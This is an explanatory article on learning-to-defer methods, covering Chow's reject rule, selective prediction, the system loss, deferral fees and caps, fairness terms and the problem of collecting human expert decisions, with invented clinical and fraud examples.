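# Learning to defer: training a system to decide when to hand a case to a person

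## What a deferral system does

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods for systems in which a model decides some cases and a person decides the rest. The developer uses the model's and the person's errors to train a rule for dividing the cases, so that the two together make fewer or less serious mistakes than either would alone. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is sixty years older and comes from research on reading printed characters.

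In most of this work the model is a classifier, a program that takes an input, such as a photograph of a mole, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "malignant" or "benign". A developer trains it on correctly labeled examples. Most classifiers also return a probability for each label, and the label with the highest probability becomes the prediction. If a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.38 for malignant and 0.62 for benign, it predicts "benign" with a confidence of 0.62. That number is trustworthy only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 62 in 100 of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.62 are right. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, that standard classifiers tend to look more certain than they should because they must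 give an answer to every input.

### Advising on every case or deciding some of them

A clinic could use such a classifier alongside a dermatologist in two ways. With decision support, the dermatologist looks at every photograph, sees the model's prediction and makes the diagnosis. With deferral, the model's label is final for some photographs, which no person looks at, and the dermatologist diagnoses the rest. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes this as a difference between information and authority, because a decision-support policy controls what the person sees and a deferral policy controls who makes the decision.

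The argument for deferral is that people are too slow and expensive to review every case, and those who do review a model's output make predictable mistakes. Punzi and colleagues describe some reviewers who reject good predictions after seeing the model fail once or twice, and others who accept obvious errors. Deferral avoids the delay, expense and mistakes of human review on the cases the model handles, but it also removes a chance to catch the model's own mistakes.

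A second, less obvious loss is that deferral picks one decision-maker per case and discards whatever the other could have contributed. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the right label depends on two facts. The model can see one (a summary of vital signs, say), and only the expert can obtain the other (the patient's spoken history). The model can use its fact to narrow four labels down to two, but then it has to guess, so it is right half the time. A model that received both facts would always be right, but a deferral system never combines them, however well it chooses who decides.

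Some systems can also give the person guidance from the model. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) gave their system three options for each chest X-ray: let the model answer, pass the case to a human reader, or pass it along with the model's guidance. They report that this worked better than the usual choice between the first two, and better than the model alone, the readers alone, or readers who had the model's guidance on every case.

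### Chow's rule

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) worked out when a machine that reads print should decline to identify a character, since worn type and electrical noise left some characters ambiguous. Chow assigned a loss to each possible outcome, including rejection, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

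In the simplest version, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and abstaining carries a fixed penalty c. If the model's best label has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for predicting is 1 − p. Predicting is therefore at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c. This gives Chow's rule, which is to predict only when p is at least 1 − c.

With c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8. A two-label classifier answers "malignant" when the probability of malignancy is above 0.8, answers "benign" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value of c to make a useful point, which is that 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. The developer needs to know which side of the threshold a case falls on, and the exact probability beyond that is irrelevant. (If c is above 0.5,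 a two-label classifier never abstains, because its best label always has at least an even chance.)

The rule also applies when some errors are worse than others, as is usually the case. The model abstains if the penalty for abstaining is below the lowest expected penalty among its possible answers. Say the penalty is 10 for a missed melanoma, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for abstaining. If the model estimates an 8% chance that a photographed mole is malignant, the expected penalty is 0.8 for answering "benign" and 0.92 for answering "malignant". Both exceed 0.5, so the model should abstain, even though it estimates a 92% chance that the mole is harmless.

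All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors, as they always do in practice. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports gains on remote-sensing images.

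### Limiting how often the model abstains

Chow's rule needs a value for c, the penalty for rejecting a case, and often nobody can supply one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point to the case where errors and rejections are measured in different units. For example, setting c might require deciding how many minutes of a dermatologist's time one missed cancer is worth.

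In selective prediction, the developer fixes the coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides itself, and aims for the fewest errors on those cases. Coverage has to be fixed because a model with no limit on abstention can eliminate its errors by never answering. Lowering coverage raises accuracy on the cases the model still decides, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this the risk-coverage trade-off.

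In practice, the developer trains the classifier first and then sets the threshold, a step that *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls coverage-calibration. If coverage must be at least 0.8, the model has to answer at least 800 of 1,000 photographs. The developer ranks the photographs by estimated risk of error and sets the threshold so that the model defers the riskiest 200.

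This formulation has the same solution as Chow's. Franc and colleagues compared three versions of the problem: a fixed penalty for abstaining, a minimum coverage, and a maximum error rate with coverage as high as possible. All three lead to the same strategy, which is to use the best available classifier, predict when the expected error is below a threshold, and abstain when it is above. When the expected error equals the threshold, the system may have to choose at random, with a set probability, to meet the coverage or error target. So a selective predictor needs only a threshold and a score that ranks cases correctly by risk, and the score doesn't strictly have to be an accurate probability.

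Mozannar and Sontag (2020) observe in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that selective classification assumes no expert downstream. In a clinic, however, somebody still has to diagnose the 200 photographs the model declined, and that person may well find them hard too.

### Scoring the whole system

Madras and colleagues redefined the system's output as the model's answer when the model answers, and the person's decision when the model passes the case on. They trained the model and its passing rule on the errors in this combined output, including the person's errors.

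Madras and colleagues made a small change to the training objective. In the older approach, every abstention adds the same fixed penalty. They replaced that penalty with the person's loss on that particular case, to which a developer can add a penalty for the person's time. They also proved that the older approach is a special case of the new one, where the person's loss never varies, for example because the person is always right.

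People vary in their accuracy, so a model's low confidence is not enough reason by itself to defer. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas that lack pigment, which the model diagnoses poorly and would normally pass to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, deferring makes the diagnosis less accurate, and the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Conversely, a doctor who knows an illness very well should receive cases of it even when the model is fairly confident.

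Three invented lesions illustrate the difference. The second and third columns give the chance of a correct diagnosis. In this example, c is 0.2 and there is no penalty for using the dermatologist's time.

| Lesion | Model | Dermatologist | Chow's rule | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented, blurred photograph | 0.62 | 0.85 | pass | pass |
| No pigment | 0.62 | 0.55 | pass | keep |
| Rare condition the clinic treats often | 0.88 | 0.97 | keep | pass |

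Both policies send two lesions to the dermatologist. The expected number of errors is 0.15 + 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.72 under Chow's rule and 0.15 + 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.56 under deferral. This drop of more than a fifth comes entirely from the choice of which lesions to send.

The first two rows have the same model confidence but need opposite deferral decisions, so no threshold on confidence can get both right. The rule needs information about the lesion itself. Madras and colleagues found this problem in their experiments. Their simpler design, which set two thresholds on the model's score, could not adjust to a person whose accuracy differed between groups. For that, they needed a design in which the passing rule also received the case as input.

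The field grew out of those experiments, in which Madras and colleagues used two datasets: COMPAS, which contains criminal defendants' records labeled for reoffending, and Heritage Health, which contains patient records. Real decisions by judges and doctors were hard to obtain, so they simulated experts using classifiers with one extra piece of information. In one scenario, they flipped the simulated expert's answers with 30% probability for younger defendants and for male patients, which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still beat both the model alone and the expert alone. They passed the expert more cases from the group where it was reliable and fewer from the other group.

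It demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but under very favorable conditions. For COMPAS, the extra information was whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently, which is part of the answer and which no judge could know at a bail hearing. The expert's weakness also depended on a single variable, age or sex, that was among the model's inputs. It is harder to establish whether real professionals' mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn, and evidence has come slowly. Nine years later, Sun and colleagues described their chest X-ray study as the first to examine learning to defer on real medical images with human readers' annotations.

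### One case from input to decision

For the blurred photograph in the table, the classifier returns "benign" with confidence 0.62. A second function, the router (many papers call it the rejector), then chooses whether the classifier or the dermatologist decides. Its input is the photograph and, in some designs, the classifier's output. Nobody has asked the dermatologist about this lesion yet, so the router relies on a pattern from past cases for which the developer had the model's prediction, the dermatologist's decision and the confirmed diagnosis. She was right about 85% of the time on photographs like this one, so the router sends the case to her.

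The photograph joins her queue with a handover message. The message is everything she is shown alongside the photograph, which may be only a notice that the case was deferred or may include a prediction or explanation, and it may affect her judgement. She can also use information the classifier didn't have, such as the patient's history or a further test. Her diagnosis replaces the classifier's "benign" as the system's final output, even if the classifier was right. If she is mistaken, her error counts against the system, as does the time she spends.

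The router leaves the lesion without pigment to the model, so "benign" is the final answer and no person looks at it. That answer has a 38% chance of being wrong. It is the better of the two options, but no sensible clinic would accept that risk. The remedy, perhaps a biopsy for every such lesion, isn't available to a system that can only choose between one model and one dermatologist. A deferral system can only be as good as the better decision-maker on each case.

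### Where people propose to use it, and what a builder has to choose

Medical imaging is the standard application. Mozannar and Sontag proposed using models to triage chest X-rays as an intermediate step where full automation faces too many obstacles. Their other example was content moderation on platforms such as Facebook, where at the time an algorithm filtered out the easily detected violations and human moderators screened the rest. In the survey preprint *AI, Meet Human* (2024), Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues justify that division on the grounds that people understand context and nuance better. Fraud screening is similar, with many transactions, mostly routine, and a small team of investigators.

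The builder of a deferral system first has to set its objective by deciding how to weigh errors against the expert's time, and whether to limit deferrals or add a fairness requirement. The builder then has to collect or simulate the expert's decisions, because the router can learn the expert's strengths only from cases the expert has decided.

The builder can train the classifier and the router together, so that the classifier specializes in the cases it will keep. In two-stage training, the builder instead leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains only the router. If several people share the work, the router must also choose among them and stay within their available hours.

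Language models complicate the data problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which the language model's way of answering is fixed and the deferral policy learns while the system is running. Human feedback arrives late, and only for the cases the policy defers.

The builder also has to decide what the handover message contains, and then test the system both before release and once it is in use. At a minimum, the tests should compare the combined system with the model alone and with the people alone on the same cases.

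## Writing down what the system should minimise

To train a model and a router for the benefit of the whole system, a builder needs one number that scores the whole system. Mozannar and Sontag define that number, the system loss, as the average cost of the final decisions:

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓₑ(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

In a hospital, x might be a chest X-ray, y the correct diagnosis and m the diagnosis that a human reader makes. The classifier h gives the X-ray a label, h(x). The router r gives it a 0 if the classifier should answer and a 1 if the reader should. The loss is ℓ for the classifier's answer and ℓₑ for using the reader, which can include her time as well as her mistakes. Each 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it doesn't, so only one of the two losses counts for any X-ray.

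E stands for an average over all the cases the system will meet and over the decisions that experts might make on each one, because two readers can disagree about the same X-ray. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that a developer can't replace the second average with one typical expert. Suppose the true severity of a condition is 3, and half the readers grade it 2 while the other half grade it 4. The average grade is right but every reader is off by one, so an objective built on the average grade would make deferral look better than it is.

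In the simplest version, a wrong final answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, whether the model or the person gives it. The system loss is then the share of cases that end in a wrong answer.

### The ideal rule

If the builder knew every relevant probability, they could find the router's best choice for each X-ray separately, because the choice on one X-ray has no effect on the cost of any other.

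If the model keeps the case, its best answer is the most probable label, and its chance of error is 1 − max P(Y = y | x), where the maximum runs over the possible labels y. If the reader takes the case, the chance of error is 1 − P(M = Y | x), where M is her decision and Y is the correct answer. Deferring is the better choice, or at least as good, when the reader's chance of error is no larger than the model's. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the rule:

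defer when P(M = Y | x) ≥ max P(Y = y | x)

The system defers when the expert's probability of being right is at least the model's highest class probability. This is Chow's rule with the fixed threshold replaced by the expert's accuracy on that kind of case. The system only has to estimate how likely the expert is to be right, not what she will decide.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and the system loss is too hard to minimise directly, so developers train with smoother substitutes for it.

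### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A hospital has 1,000 X-rays of three kinds, and the router can tell the kinds apart.

| Group | X-rays | Model right | Reader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 97% | 94% |
| B | 300 | 80% | 90% |
| C | 100 | 60% | 55% |

The model alone gets 582 + 240 + 60 = 882 X-rays right. The reader alone gets 564 + 270 + 55 = 889 right, so a hospital that had to use only one of them would choose the reader.

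A rule that defers whenever the model's confidence is low would send the reader groups B and C, and the system would get 582 + 270 + 55 = 907 right. The ideal rule sends her only B, because both do badly on C but the model does slightly better. The system then gets 582 + 270 + 60 = 912 right. That is 23 more correct diagnoses than the reader makes alone, and she reads 300 X-rays instead of 1,000.

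### When the expert knows more than the model

Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who has information that the classifier and router lack, such as an older scan. The ideal rule still applies, but P(M = Y | x) is now her average accuracy across cases that look the same to the router.

That average can hide large differences within a group. Suppose 200 of the 300 patients in group B have an older scan on file, and the reader is correct for 96% of them. For the other 100, she is correct for only 78%. Her overall accuracy on B is still 90%. The model, which sees no older scans, is right 80% of the time in both subgroups.

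A router that can't distinguish these patients defers all 300. If the developer adds one input, whether an older scan exists, the router can keep the 100 patients without one, and the total rises from 912 to 914. The gain is small here, but the input is easy to provide because the router doesn't need the scan itself. Without some input of this kind, the router can't learn which patients the reader knows more about, however much training data it has.

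### Charging for the expert's time

So far the objective has left out the reader's time. Mozannar and Sontag allow a penalty for it, c(x), which is added to the penalty for her errors and can be larger for cases that take longer. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum for each of several experts, although its experts are other models and the added penalty covers computing.

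With a fee, the rule is to defer when the expert's probability of being right, minus the fee, is at least the model's. The fee has to be in the same units as the errors. If a wrong diagnosis costs 1, a fee of 0.05 means that the hospital would accept one more wrong diagnosis to save 20 readings. This table gives the total cost of errors and fees for the 1,000 invented X-rays:

| Fee per deferral | Model alone | Defer B | Defer B and C | Reader alone |
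|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 88 | 93 | 111 |
| 0.05 | 118 | 103 | 113 | 161 |
| 0.10 | 118 | 118 | 133 | 211 |
| 0.15 | 118 | 133 | 153 | 261 |

Deferring B stops being worthwhile at a fee of 0.10, the difference between the reader's 90% accuracy and the model's 80%. At those rates, 300 readings prevent 30 errors, so the hospital pays for ten readings per error prevented. Above that fee, the cheapest system never defers. A much smaller fee, 0.007, cancels the reader's overall advantage.

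### Missed findings and false alarms

As with Chow's rule, some errors can cost more than others. To see how this changes deferral, split the errors in the invented example into two kinds:

| Group | Model misses | Model false alarms | Reader misses | Reader false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 15 | 5 | 40 |

The accuracies are the same as before, but a miss now adds 10 to the loss, a false alarm adds 1, and there is no fee. On group B, the model's loss is 10 × 10 + 50 = 150 and the reader's is 20 × 10 + 10 = 210, so B should stay with the model even though the reader makes half as many mistakes. On group C, the model's loss is 265 and the reader's is 90, so C should go to the reader.

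This reverses the earlier answer. Deferring only C gives a total loss of 330, against 505 for the model alone. Deferring only B, the policy with the most correct diagnoses, gives 565, which is worse than using the model alone. Deferring group B stops being better than leaving it to the model once a miss counts as much as four false alarms.

The example holds the model's labels fixed, which a sensible developer wouldn't do. With these costs, the model should give whichever label has the lowest expected cost, so it would raise more alarms and miss fewer cases. The router should then compare that expected cost with the expert's expected cost plus any fee.

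One way to train for this is to give more weight to examples where a mistake would be worse. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, multiply each training example's loss by how bad it would be to get it wrong. They do this for both the classifier and the model that predicts whether an expert will be right. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, each X-ray with a finding counts as much as ten without one.

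Someone still has to supply the costs. Alves and colleagues worked with bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, so a system that approved everyone would be almost 99% accurate but catch no fraud. They had no set costs for errors, but they had a target of catching as much fraud as possible while rejecting no more than 5% of honest applicants. From this they estimated that a false alarm should cost 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, which makes one missed fraud about as bad as turning away 17 or 18 honest applicants. Because that ratio was an estimate, they also tested values five times higher and five times lower.

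### A limit on deferrals

A hospital that can't put a price on the reader's time can limit her workload instead. Okati and colleagues minimise the system loss with a cap b on the share of cases that go to people. The expected gain from deferring a case is the model's expected loss minus the expert's. They prove that, for any fixed model, the best policy is to defer the cases whose expected gain is above a threshold.

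If the cap leaves room for every case with a positive gain, the threshold is zero and the policy is the same as the ideal rule. Otherwise, the threshold rises until the cases above it fit within the cap. A threshold of 0.05 has the same effect as a fee of 0.05, except that the hospital chooses the workload, which determines the fee.

Error costs are equal again in this example, but the reader has time for only 150 of the 1,000 X-rays. If the router's input doesn't show which patients have an older scan, every X-ray in group B has the same expected gain, 0.10, so the router can send any 150 of them. The expected number of correct answers is then 882 + 15 = 897. If the input does show this, the 200 patients with an older scan have an expected gain of 0.16 each, and everyone else has a negative one. Sending 150 of those 200 raises the total to 882 + 24 = 906. The extra input adds nine expected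 correct diagnoses, compared with two when the reader had plenty of time.

In the example, the formula puts the threshold at exactly 0.16, and no X-ray has a gain above 0.16, so the policy, read literally, defers nobody. The system can break the tie at random, as in selective prediction, by deferring each of the 200 patients with a probability of three quarters.

Charusaie and Samadi (2024) show in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that finding the best policy under a cap is NP-hard when the possible inputs form a finite list and each must go entirely to the model or entirely to the expert. This means that no known method solves every such problem quickly. The task resembles packing a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit, where the best items may not fill the bag exactly. Allowing some random choices makes the problem much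 easier. In practice, scores that vary continuously seldom tie, so a developer can rank the cases by estimated gain.

A tight cap on deferrals also forces the model to answer cases it handles badly. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) calls this overly conservative deferral and recommends that developers check how often the system relies on unreliable predictions at their chosen deferral rate.

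### Differences in error between groups

If A, B and C were groups of patients, the system that defers only B would be right for 97% of A, 90% of B and 60% of C. The system loss counts only the total, so it doesn't penalise the gap in accuracy between group C and the other two.

Madras and colleagues add one. For two groups, their objective is the system loss plus α × D, where

D = ½ ( |FPR₁ − FPR₂| + |FNR₁ − FNR₂| )

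The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the condition whom it misses. D is zero when both rates are the same in the two groups, a standard called equalized odds. The developer sets the weight α. D is calculated from the system's final decisions, so it includes any bias in the human decisions on deferred cases.

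Averaging the two differences can make a large one look moderate. If the false-positive rates match but the false-negative rates differ by 0.30, D is 0.15. Charusaie and Samadi instead put a fixed limit on the larger of the two differences, so a developer can set the largest acceptable gap rather than guess at a weight.

Deferral can narrow a gap between groups by sending each group's cases to the decision-maker, model or person, that treats that group better. In their early experiments, Madras and colleagues simulated a strongly biased decision-maker by training a classifier with a negative fairness weight, which rewarded it for treating the groups differently. Their deferring model offset some of this bias by deferring cases from the two groups at different rates. It balanced accuracy and fairness better than a model that ignored who would decide the deferred cases.

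A router can also satisfy a fairness term without helping anybody. Suppose the penalty in the invented X-ray example is α times the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. The router cannot raise group C's accuracy above 60%, but it can shrink the difference from 37 points to 34 by sending all of group A to the reader, who is less accurate on that group than the model. This results in 18 fewer correct diagnoses, yet it minimises the objective whenever α is above 0.6. A developer who adds a fairness term should therefore check each group's error rate as well as the difference.

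Deferral can also create a gap between groups that neither the model nor the person had. For example, two groups of authors might each have 100 harmless posts. The classifier wrongly flags 20 posts in each group and a moderator would wrongly flag 10 in each, so each has the same false-positive rate for both groups. In the first group, the classifier has low confidence in its 20 mistakes, so the router sends those posts to the moderator, who wrongly flags only 2 of them. In the second group, the classifier makes its mistakes with high confidence, so the router defers nothing and all 20 posts stay flagged. The system has a false-positive rate of 2% for the first group and 20% for the second.

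In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Their classifier's false-positive rates for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets differed by 0.226. They paired it with a simulated expert whose rates differed by 0.03, and deferred to the expert when the expert seemed more likely to be right. The combined system's rates differed by 0.449, about twice as much as the classifier's. With another simulated expert, who was less accurate on tweets not in African-American English and whose rates differed by 0.084, the system's difference fell to 0.151. So a developer can't predict how fair the combined system will be by testing the classifier and the expert separately.

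High-confidence mistakes are a particular danger for rules that defer only on low confidence. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that abstain when unsure on five datasets, including chest X-rays labeled for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid and then fail on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy, but accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose and sometimes fell on the X-rays, and consistently fell on a dataset of celebrity photographs.

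Correcting for groups requires knowing who belongs to them. The simpler design that Madras and colleagues tested uses a separate threshold for each group, so it needs the group of every new patient. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) object that a clinic may not have this information. Their system uses group labels only in training, to build a specialized predictor for each group. For a new patient, it uses only the image to choose among these predictors and the clinician. They report that, on a benchmark they designed, the system achieved better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and workload than methods that handle fairness and deferral separately.

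Many methods still leave fairness out. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* has no fairness constraint, and acknowledges that deferral could make the system more or less fair than the model alone. It also describes a privacy problem in loan systems, where the pattern of which applicants get referred to a person could reveal demographic information about them.

### Assumptions behind the objective

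Every version of the system loss compares decisions with a correct answer, y. For many tasks, the closest thing to a correct answer is a label that several people agreed on. In one widely used set of tweets, y is the majority vote of three annotators. If a developer uses one of those annotators as the expert, the loss compares that person's answers with labels they helped choose. This makes deferral look better than it would with an expert who hadn't voted on the labels.

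The formula also treats the expert's decision as final, with no term for a colleague who overrules her or for a further test she orders before deciding. To allow for these, or to combine her judgement with the model's as Zhang and colleagues do, a builder has to add separate actions with their own costs.

The weakest assumption is that P(M = Y | x), the expert's accuracy on a case, depends only on the X-ray and the expert reading it, not on which other cases the router sends her. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Much of the Same* with 226 online participants, who each sorted 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". All the images came from the same two pools, but some participants saw equal numbers of each kind, while others saw a set in which one kind made up 90%.

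Participants who saw a set of galaxies that was 90% smooth classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw an even mix. This may be because people grow suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row and switch when they shouldn't, although Pesenti and colleagues treat this explanation as exploratory. The participants were not professionals. A 90% share is extreme but not unrealistic, since two of the three deferral methods the researchers tested produced deferred sets about that lopsided when one kind of galaxy was made rare in the training data.

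In the invented hospital, the only reason to defer group B is that the reader is ten percentage points more accurate than the model. A drop in her accuracy like the one in the galaxy study would erase that advantage. The hospital might have measured her 90% accuracy on all kinds of X-rays, but once the router is running she sees only group B. The information in the handover message can also change her accuracy, and the system loss has no term for either effect.

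## Collecting the human decisions the router learns from

The last section used invented accuracy figures for its hospital. A real hospital has to estimate them from past cases, and a case is useful only if the record includes the X-ray, the correct diagnosis, and the diagnosis the reader made from that same X-ray. Without the reader's diagnosis, a developer can train a classifier but learns nothing about the reader. If the correct diagnosis is missing instead, the developer can train a model to imitate the reader but can't tell when she was wrong.

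Few datasets include the input, the correct answer and what an individual person decided. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, point out that most pair an input only with a correct answer, which may come from a lab test or from a majority vote that hides each person's decision. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, encountered this problem with CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. A companion dataset records individual people's answers for the 10,000 test images but not for the 50,000 images that developers train on.

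### What a company's own records leave out

A company that already uses people and models together usually can't get all the human decisions it needs from its existing records. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using online fraud screening as an example. A model processes thousands of purchases a day, and analysts review perhaps 5% of them. Standard learning to defer needs an analyst's decision on every training case, so the other 95% of the records are incomplete. Methods for several experts need every analyst's decision on every case. If a team of five all reviewed the same purchases, they would get through a fifth as many as they would by dividing the work.

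Mozannar and Sontag had suggested training a model of the person on the cases she decided and using it to predict her decisions on the rest. Leitão and colleagues object that analysts don't review a random sample. They see the purchases that the classifier marks as doubtful. An analyst who is right on 80% of those might be right on 99% of the routine ones, or she might approve them without looking, and no one can tell which from the records.

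They also object to labels that depend on the people whose accuracy is being measured, as with the tweets, where the annotators' own votes determined the correct answer. If a company stores the analyst's verdict as the label, her recorded accuracy is 100%, and a router trained on those records would send her every case the fee allows.

Even when the label doesn't come from the analyst, her decision can determine whether anyone ever observes it. If she declines a purchase, it never goes through, so nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. The same thing happens when a judge refuses bail or a bank refuses a loan, and researchers call it the selective labels problem. Say the analyst reviews 100 purchases and declines 40, and 3 of the 60 she approved turn out to be fraudulent. The company knows she missed three frauds, but not how many of the 40 declined purchases were legitimate.

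We can still rank the two analysts. If a colleague also declines 40 out of 100 similar purchases but misses 9 frauds, he is probably the worse judge. But the ideal deferral rule compares an analyst's probability of deciding correctly with the model's, and a ranking doesn't give that probability.

A shortage of human decisions mostly affects the router. A developer can train the classifier on every case that has a correct answer, and train the router on the smaller set that also has the person's decision. In 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, Charusaie and colleagues found that this worked better than training the two together when the expert had labeled only a small share of the images. Separate training can reduce accuracy, however, when expert decisions are plentiful.

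### Simulated experts

Most researchers avoid the shortage of human decisions by writing a program to simulate the expert. For CIFAR-10, Charusaie and colleagues reused one from Mozannar and Sontag that is always right on five of the ten categories and guesses on the others. In *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), Tailor, Patra and colleagues gave each simulated expert one category that it always got right, or five when the task was recognizing traffic signs. On the other categories, the expert was right with a set probability, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.95, and otherwise guessed.

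These programs make routing unrealistically easy. Their accuracy depends on the image's category, which the classifier is already learning to recognize, so a system that can tell a frog from an airplane has nearly all the information it needs to predict when the expert will be right. A radiologist's accuracy may also depend on things that aren't in the image, such as whether she has an older scan. The programs also make mistakes at random within a category, so no photograph in that category is harder for them than another. If people struggle with the same blurred images that the classifier gets wrong, deferral helps less than the simulation suggests.

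The expert's strengths are also very large. Someone guessing among ten categories gets five photographs in a row right about once in 100,000 tries, so five answers per category are enough to identify the expert's specialty. The invented hospital reader's accuracy differs from the model's by 3 percentage points on group A, 10 on B and 5 on C. Estimating her accuracy to within those margins with 95% confidence takes roughly 240 decisions on A, 35 on B and 380 on C. Only one X-ray in ten belongs to C, so a random sample would need about 3,800 X-rays, each with her diagnosis and a confirmed one. These figures hold only if somebody has already sorted the X-rays into the right groups, but in practice the router has to learn the groups itself.

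### Choosing which cases to have labeled

If each human decision is expensive, it makes sense to ask for the informative ones. Charusaie and colleagues designed a procedure for this called Disagreement on Disagreements. The developer starts with a large set of rules, each predicting which cases the expert will get wrong. The developer then finds cases where the rules disagree, asks the expert to decide some of them, and drops every rule that her answers contradict. After several rounds, the developer uses a surviving rule to predict her mistakes on all the other cases, and trains the classifier and router on the completed data.

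Suppose a reader is right on every X-ray above a certain sharpness and wrong on every X-ray below it, and sharpness has 1,000 possible levels. If each question uses an X-ray from the middle of the remaining range, each answer eliminates half the possible cutoffs, so about ten answers are enough to find the right one. Charusaie and colleagues prove that choosing cases can similarly reduce the number of decisions needed in more general settings. In their bounds, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms, cutting the target error from 10% to 1% multiplies that number by about 200 with random sampling, but only by about two when the procedure picks the cases.

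The proof requires that some classifier and router could together make no mistakes, and that an exact rule determines when the expert errs. Real readers of X-rays don't err by an exact rule. If a reader is right 90% of the time on one kind of X-ray, a single mistake is enough to eliminate the best candidate permanently. The 2022 test used synthetic data in which each case was a number between 0 and 1, and the expert was right up to 0.3 and wrong above it. The procedure needed fewer expert decisions there, but the data met the conditions it was built for. Charusaie and colleagues thought it was feasible to extend the procedure to imperfect systems and left that to later work.

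### Working with incomplete records

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) presents a system that can be trained even when some experts have skipped some cases. Nguyen and colleagues fit it with Expectation-Maximisation, a standard algorithm for data with gaps. The algorithm uses the current model to estimate the probability of each possible value of a missing entry, refits the model with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. A missing decision might count as 0.9 of a right answer and 0.1 of a wrong one, which preserves the uncertainty that would be lost by filling in a single guess. Nguyen and colleagues report that the system matches or beats earlier methods on synthetic and real-world datasets. It can also control how much work each expert receives.

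This only partly answers the objection about non-random review. If analysts mostly see doubtful purchases but have reviewed some at every level of model confidence, the estimates can adjust for confidence. If they have never reviewed a routine purchase, the algorithm has to extrapolate, and there is no way to check from the data whether it does so correctly. The obvious fix is to add a small random sample of routine purchases to the analysts' queue, which takes some of their time but provides data on those cases.

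### Adapting to someone new

A router trained on one radiologist's decisions no longer fits when a colleague takes over her shift. Tailor and colleagues propose that each expert first decide a small set of old cases with known answers. A neural network condenses those decisions into a description of the expert, which the router receives along with each new case. In one version, the network gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new one, so an expert who is inaccurate overall can still receive photographs of cars if she labeled the cars in the old set correctly.

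In this 2024 study, the adaptive system trained on ten simulated experts, five of whom were replaced with new ones for the test. The warm-up was 50 decisions for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. The adaptive system beat a router built for the average expert, but its advantage shrank as the experts' strengths became more alike.

Fifty decisions spread over ten categories is about five per category. That is enough to find the one category a simulated expert always gets right, but the invented hospital reader would need about 35 decisions for group B alone. The method also assumes that new experts come from the same population as those in training. When an expert had no warm-up decisions, the network version sent nearly 99% of cases to the model. Tailor and colleagues consider this the safe choice, but it means the model also decides the cases it is worst at.

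*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) removes the need for expert decisions on the training images. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the Expert-Agnostic method represents each expert's performance in Bayesian terms, describing her accuracy with probabilities that can change as evidence comes in.

### Learning from deferred cases only

Once the system is live, the developer sees the reader's decision only on the cases the router sends her. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a standard deferral system can't retrain on its own records, because the cases it kept lack a human decision and differ from the ones it deferred.

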